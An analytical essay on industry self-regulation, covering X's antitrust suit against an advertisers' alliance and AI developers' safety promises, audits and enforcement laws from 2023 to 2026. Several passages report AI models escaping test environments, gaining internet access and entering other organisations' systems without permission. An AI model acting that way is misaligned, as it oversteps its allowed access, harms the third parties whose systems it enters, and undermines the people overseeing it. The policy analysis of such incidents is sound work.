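X lost the first round on 26 March 2026, when Judge Jane Boyle dismissed its case against the WFA and companies including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive, as Reuters reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). A private company that sues under antitrust law must show an injury caused by reduced competition, and lost business alone is not enough. According to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026), she reasoned that even if the advertisers had meant to help X's rivals, X had not shown that their conduct let those rivals corner the market. She barred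 X from filing the same claims again, and TechSpot quotes her as having "no qualm" about doing so.

The video platform Rumble, which had sued the WFA and others over similar allegations, also lost. This was partly because it had sued in the wrong court, and it could sue again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

X appealed, but settled with the WFA on 29 July 2026, a week before its written argument was due. In announcing the settlement, the federation promised that it "will not form or restart GARM or a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026). A spokesperson would not discuss the terms or the position of the other companies X had sued, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*.

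### The case against the agencies

In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states sued three of the largest advertising agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. At the same time, they announced a proposed settlement that would stop the agencies from jointly avoiding platforms because of their political views (Peters, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Victory to Restore Competition and Free Speech* (2026) extends the accusation to the six biggest groups, which handled about 52 per cent of American spending on media advertising in 2023.

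X claimed that its customers had boycotted it, whereas the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) accuses the agencies, as sellers of a service, of agreeing not to compete with one another. It argues that each agency would otherwise have tried to win clients with better or cheaper brand-safety tools. It cites a 2019 email exchange in which Publicis executives responded to WPP's brand-safety guidebook by planning their own with "a lot more action". With a common floor, each agency could turn down advertising space without worrying that a rival would buy it and reach more people.

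The complaint includes several embarrassing messages. In an email to the agencies, the Alliance's leader quoted the rule from the film *Fight Club* against talking about Fight Club. In 2021 he suggested a wider definition of misinformation and gave the conservative website Breitbart as an example of what it should cover.

But a complaint contains only one side's evidence, and a settlement means no judge has to test it. The FTC says that conservative publishers' advertising sales fell dramatically as the new category came in, but advertisers who disliked those sites could have left them without any agreement. The FTC's theory also presents advertisers as victims of the common floor, which is awkward because their own federation set up the Alliance.

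### Unlawful boycott or lawful cooperation

On one reading, the Alliance closed because it had broken the law and was about to be found out. Companies that controlled a large part of the advertising market had agreed on political content they would not pay for, and they closed the organisation a month after Congress exposed the agreement. Members' later behaviour gives this view some support. Four days after the closure, WPP told business partners that it would keep following the Alliance's standards, and a trade association executive wrote of waiting to see "where the political chips fall" after the presidential election.

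On the other reading, the Alliance was a lawful forum that its owner could not afford to defend. Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If X had proved losses of $1 billion, the award would have been $3 billion, so even a 2 per cent chance of losing would have had an expected cost of $60 million before legal fees. That is a lot for a trade association to risk on a side project. The case took more than nineteen months to reach a ruling in the WFA's favour, and X could still appeal.

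The second reading better explains why the Alliance closed two days after the lawsuit, long before any ruling. It also explains why the WFA promised never to restart the Alliance even though it had won in court. That promise would be strange if the WFA had cared only about legal merit.

Whether the Alliance acted lawfully is a separate and open question. Judge Boyle ruled that X had no antitrust claim, but she did not have to decide whether agencies had weakened competition for their own clients' business. The FTC also does not need to prove the kind of injury that X failed to show. The common vocabulary seems easy to defend, since advertisers could use it to make different choices. A joint decision to deny money to particular kinds of political publisher is harder to defend, especially if the members had a specific website in mind.

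### Shared tools and shared judgments

GIFCT's database and the advertisers' Alliance both used common definitions to help competitors respond to harmful content. GIFCT members share the database but decide separately what to do with each match, and GIFCT states that it does not dictate how they use the hashes. The Alliance's floor was a shared judgment about which other businesses deserved advertising money, and businesses that lost money because of it had a reason to sue.

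The difference also affects members' incentives. A company that left GIFCT would have to find known terrorist videos without help. Advertisers had little to lose by leaving the Alliance because they could still use its published categories for free, and the lawsuit gave them a strong reason to leave.

Politics may also explain the difference. Hardly anyone in Congress defends terrorist videos, while misinformation divides the parties, so the Alliance might have drawn an attack even if it had only shared software. Also, unlike X, people whose videos a platform wrongly removes rarely have the money to sue. With so few consortia, these explanations are hard to separate.

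The climate alliances followed a similar pattern. The banks' net-zero alliance also faced antitrust accusations and closed, while the asset managers' group survived by dropping its main commitment. In each case, members found it hardest to keep their shared promise about how to treat other companies.

The EU's disinformation code, though, contains shared judgments as well as shared procedures, and it has lasted. A public authority backed it, which gave members better legal cover than a private agreement would and made refusal riskier, and members responded by promising less.

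## What AI developers promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers have made their safety promises mainly to governments and the public. No industry body can fine or expel a developer for breaking one, so the record since 2023 shows how these companies behave when they risk little except their reputation by breaking a promise.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises, to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

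- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research AI's risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

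The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release new models slightly weaker than GPT-4 without the commitments applying to them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulation dealt with the same issues, and the White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them.

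### Scoring sixteen companies

The fullest check came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Four researchers turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

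The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September ones 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. These comparisons are almost the same because the forum's six members had all signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37 per cent, no better than the weakest September signatories. It is an unusual case because much of its staff had left for Microsoft in 2024, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. More likely, the July signatories scored higher because they already did much of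 what they were promising.

The scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
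| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Some of the high scores mean little. Every company got credit for joining a forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven, though, belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got full marks by default. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

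Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. The low scores may reflect secrecy more than weak security. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has good reason to guard them and to keep its methods private. Some of the eleven also did little model development of their own. The 34 per cent average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more worrying, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it.

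The same problem affects the whole study. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score nothing for them. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even a deserved point doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise.

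### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

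At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published by the British government. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No other joint promise by AI developers has been as strict, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

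According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks by March 2026, compared with the twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

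These criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke those commitments. But one of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so outsiders can't tell when a company should have stopped.

### Late and missing reports

Some developers published their frameworks late. At the Seoul deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft, which applied to future models it was not yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months and missed that date too, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). It published the final version in August 2025.

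Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, said it was meeting the commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. The narrow scope of the White House commitments gave that argument some support.

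When a report comes out three weeks late, people are already using the model, so the report can no longer help anyone outside the company question the release decision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic followed an important part of its framework when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 it introduced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, although it wasn't sure its models were dangerous enough to require them. These safeguards included software that blocks questions about making chemical and biological weapons.

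Anthropic also changed its own rules. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had crowded out better testing. In May 2025, the month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, it decided that they need not protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger. Both reasons were plausible, but Anthropic itself judged whether they justified the changes.

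On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it did so partly because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards the policy would eventually require. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

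Competition was the central reason, which makes this another case of the free-rider problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

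Anthropic would still delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a model that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has strong safeguards, and Anthropic would wait until its own were as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards. A company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause during such a race, which is also when the public might most want somebody to slow down.

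Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, note that this exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

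They were critical of the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception when needed. They thought dropping the promise openly was more honest than either. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might have forced the company to stop.

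Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of nonbinding safety goals and a public risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund value the reports because they cover some models that the company uses only internally. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

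The argument that withdrawing the promise to pause was more honest is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused. But a public promise is also embarrassing to break, and Anthropic itself credits the old policy with pushing its staff to build better safeguards. The company withdrew the promise before it was tested, acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for cases where competitors were careless.

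Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy from April and May 2026. In November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, based on what it expected of future models. For this threshold, the February version called for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development and a risk report reviewed by an outsider, but not a pause.

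Eight days after that filing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that dropping the promise damaged Anthropic's reputation among some experts, but they don't show that customers or investors cared.

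### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. Axios reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers.

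These pauses are the best evidence that one company can stop despite competition. The evidence is limited, because the second pause lasted only eleven days and OpenAI was repairing its own security. OpenAI had a direct interest in that repair, since a model that escapes its developer's control could do the developer enormous damage. Anthropic's argument concerns a different case, in which a company might have to wait months or years for safeguards nobody has invented.

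OpenAI hasn't promised to make that kind of sacrifice either. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The joint promises made in late 2026 are less demanding than those made in Seoul. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

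The signatories were more cautious about outside testing. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, they agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could sign this without changing anything. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare, but they set no date.

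The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, and said the list was still open. By the next day, the Dutch version listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the six companies that had joined the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris, so the Call covers frontier development poorly.

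The Dumfries House Principles are broader still. King Charles met AI leaders at the Scottish house in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks. The foundation published the ten principles on 4 December. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), they include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

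It is unclear who is bound by the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions participants from these companies without listing any signatories.

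Each principle comes with practical implications, and a few are specific enough to check. One, according to Thesis9, is that anyone facing a major decision about health, justice, education or security in which AI played a part should be able to appeal to a person. A campaigner could hold a company to that. But it would be hard to show that a developer had broken a promise to be prudent, and the researchers who scored the White House commitments had already warned that vague wording lets companies and the public interpret a promise differently.

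### Promises that served the business

Developers have mostly kept the promises that helped them sell their products. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the indicator for reporting its models' limitations. Marking AI-generated images also suits developers, because it protects them from some of the blame for fakes and because six of the eight companies with sound or image models sat on the steering committee of the group that writes the main technical standard.

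The pattern has exceptions. Paying outsiders to find flaws is cheap and useful to a company, yet half of the sixteen companies scored zero for it. Conversely, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, which exposed them to criticism that their competitors avoided. But such access may also reassure customers and politicians, so it is hard to say that any promise went wholly against a company's interests.

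Cost seems to explain better than sales which commitments developers kept. Anthropic said it had been able to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and it has kept them. It gave up the commitment that could have stopped it from training its next model while its competitors trained theirs.

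## The 2026 audit accord and the proposed standards authority

Before 2026, developers mostly judged for themselves whether they had kept their promises. Two schemes from that year would give outsiders part of that job. In an accord with the White House, six companies agreed to hire auditors to check their safety controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

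### Four points and six signatures

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The text runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

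1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

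Banks manage risk in much the same way. The clause on hacking came from more recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their limits.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wrote the text himself. He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

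The accord created no new legal duties, though it left open that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. A company that announced an audit and never held one might be breaking the ban on deceptive practices that the commission enforces, but this could be tested only if an agency were willing to bring a case.

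### The deadlines

The four points had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Stan lists what each company agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
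| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline, because the board meeting is only an aim.

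The order of the deadlines is also odd. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the company's own standards, which the auditor needs as criteria. The auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, but more likely the company will decide what its auditor checks, as Facebook did when it supplied the definitions for its audit under the Digital Services Act.

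The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Some of them already do so in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. The forum identifies good practice, supports research and helps companies share information, none of which requires it to rule on a member's conduct.

### From a federal body to a private one

The idea of a standards authority came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a July 2026 essay, he proposed an American-led body similar to FINRA and called for testing of advanced models to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN reporting that the essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a body that would test models before release.

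The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and by late September they were planning a private version. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, relaying reports by The Information and others, says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

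The third job would fill a gap in the accord, which does not define who counts as a qualified auditor. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority could certify anyone.

The plan remains unofficial, and the reports don't cover what the authority could do to a company that ignored it, whereas FINRA's powers are much clearer.

### How FINRA handles a case

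Suppose a stockbroker in Ohio keeps buying and selling shares in a retired couple's account to earn commissions, a practice called churning, and his firm ignores it.

The firm had to join FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and for ordinary stockbrokers that means FINRA. The broker also had to register with it.

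FINRA writes its own rules on how brokers treat customers, but it must send any important rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

When the couple complain, FINRA's investigators can demand the firm's records and question the broker under oath. If he refuses to answer, FINRA can bar him for that alone. The Press Complaints Commission had no such power over newspapers.

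If the broker won't settle, FINRA's enforcement staff bring the case before a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people with experience in the industry. The panel can fine or suspend him or his firm, expel the firm, or bar him from working for any member. Because firms have to be members, a bar shuts him out of almost the entire business. FINRA's fines can be large. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers.

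The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. This supervision also limits what FINRA may do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in a fast-track proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would be putting a company out of business without government approval.

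Even this system missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage firm for years, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which was mostly outside their authority.

### What the private version would lack

| Feature | FINRA | Private AI authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law | Voluntary |
| Rules | SEC approves them | No government approval |
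| Board | Outsiders outnumber industry members | Not announced |
| Fines | Yes | Not announced |
| Bars from the industry | Yes | Impossible without a law |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | No public agency to appeal to |

The companies could fix some of this themselves by giving outsiders most of the board seats and signing contracts that allow the authority to fine them. But they could not make a competitor join or keep an expelled company from selling AI.

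Compulsory membership matters most when a ruling is expensive to follow. Suppose the private authority tells a member to test its new model for two more months, which would cost the company $300 million in sales. If membership is worth $50 million a year because it reassures customers, the company would make more money by resigning and releasing the model. A stockbroking firm can't escape a FINRA ruling this way, because it would have to stop trading with the public if it resigned.

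Without a public supervisor, any authority that tries to be strict also risks breaking antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court found that the New York Stock Exchange had broken that law by making its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. But in 1975 the court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC supervised the rates.

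A group of AI developers that delayed a competitor's model would look more like the exchange in the first case. It could reduce its legal risk by giving the competitor a fair hearing and publishing its reasons, but it might still face the kind of lawsuit that closed the advertisers' alliance. A private authority would be safest if it published standards and left companies free to ignore them, but this would also make it weak.

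### Laws that make promises enforceable

Neither scheme has its own enforcement law, but three existing laws allow public authorities to act against a developer over some of the conduct the schemes cover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
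| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties on new general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break these rules. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

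California's SB 53 turns some voluntary commitments into legal duties, but each company still decides what to promise. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its most ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for California and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from that policy in February 2026, but the law did not require the company to keep that promise.

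SB 53 does not require outside audits either, but it could help enforce the accord. If OpenAI wrote into its California framework that an external auditor would check its controls every year, and then skipped a year, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A company that wants the freedom to skip a year therefore has a reason to leave the audits out of its framework. When the EU's disinformation code gained legal backing, platforms similarly cut the number of commitments they accepted.

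New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. The main differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Congress could override both laws, and Duball notes that it has already tried to override state rules on AI. Congress has not agreed on a national law to replace them, and Trump opposes one.

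The European Union has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

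The safety chapter requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except in cases such as when a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and in a serious case it can restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. These powers give Europe something like the upper levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the accord has no equivalent.

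The difference in penalties is large enough to affect whether a company complies. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion skips a test that both California's and Europe's rules require, releases its model a month early and earns an extra €90 million. California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, which would not deter it even if the state was certain to find out. The maximum European fine would be €900 million, so a 10 per cent chance of paying it would cancel the gain.

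The Commission has been able to impose these fines for only four months, so its willingness to use them is unproven. It also has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missed test. But a developer faces the risk even if it doesn't join anything.

AI developers also face pressure from American courts. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a California law against computer fraud and that the company cannot use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits usually come after the harm that the accord is meant to prevent.

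### Whether the promises suit the companies

Most of the accord costs the signatories little, since an internal team, a board committee and an auditor are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Preventing a model from breaking into other companies' computers also protects its developer from lawsuits and embarrassment. So the accord mostly meets the condition that rules should suit the members, and we can expect the companies to carry out the visible parts of it.

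Checks are harder for a company to accept when they would delay a product. According to internal emails seen by The New York Times, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Duball adds that staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. Under the accord, an internal team would report such concerns to the board committee. But the accord's four points set no level of risk at which a company must stop training or postpone a release, and no deadline for fixing a problem.

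The Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The 2026 accord was drafted by a group led by a company that would have to follow it. It covers who checks and reports, but leaves each company to make the expensive decision of when to stop. This fits the pattern in alcohol advertising, where brewers obeyed a limit on young audiences that they had set high enough to cause them little trouble.

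A standards authority could be more demanding, because it would set common tests for all its members. A developer loses less by delaying a model if its main competitors must delay theirs for the same reason. That gives Google, OpenAI and Anthropic an interest in a strict authority, as long as no competitor outside it can catch up during a delay.

### Judges and penalties

Neither scheme yet has an adjudicator. Under the accord, if OpenAI's auditor reported that the company's controls were failing and the company disagreed, its board committee would decide.

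Independent directors can be useful judges because they don't manage the product under review. But they still owe their duties to the company, and a controlling shareholder can replace them. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so members of Meta's committee would keep their seats only as long as he wanted. The Press Complaints Commission had its faults, but most of its members came from outside the industry it judged.

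The task force could become an outside judge. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Officials have already persuaded the companies to accept dates, which is more than the White House did after the 2023 commitments, when it assigned nobody to check. However, the task force has no announced power to inspect or punish companies.

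The only penalty is therefore bad publicity. The December deadlines make that penalty a little more effective, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether xAI has hired an auditor. But a precise date may not be enough, since xAI missed the Seoul deadline for its final safety framework by about six months and faced no formal penalty.

The authority could do better by refusing to certify weak auditors and expelling members that hid safety incidents. A customer such as a bank might then insist on buying from a member. Without that demand, expulsion would do a company very little harm.

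### What outsiders would be able to check

The accord's third point allows an "auditor or evaluator", and the two can do very different work. An auditor works from stated criteria, while an evaluator may investigate an open question, such as how fast a company's models are improving.

Suppose a developer invites an evaluator to find out how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The accord's four points don't give the evaluator a right to any particular records, so the developer can decide what to show. The developer could also remove evidence from the report before publication, on the grounds that the details would help other developers speed up.

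That reason could be genuine, but readers would get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it. They would have to trust the evaluator's judgment and trust that the company had removed only what was dangerous to publish. Re-checks like those in Gujarat could help if a second evaluator, or a government institute, saw the full evidence and published only whether it agreed with the first.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or deal with conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep the promise with checks of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, and another might exclude its greatest risks from the audit. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and have their own work reviewed by outsiders. She runs a company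 that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but the gaps she describes are real.

Auditors will also need both engineering and accounting expertise, which seldom go together. Engineers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, while accountants can check whether a company follows its own procedures. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, recently announced a service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Checking how a frontier developer trains its models is a bigger job, but the same combination of skills would help.

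None of the four points requires a company to publish its auditor's report. A confidential report may be more candid, as INPO found with its nuclear inspections. But INPO's inspectors shared their ratings with the insurer, and an uncooperative plant still had to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the accord, an auditor who found something alarming would report it to the company's board and have no duty to tell anyone else.

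### How much of the frontier the schemes cover

The accord's six signatories include most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon. No Chinese developer has signed, not even Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments. The number of signatories slightly overstates the accord's coverage because one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker, although it also trains models.

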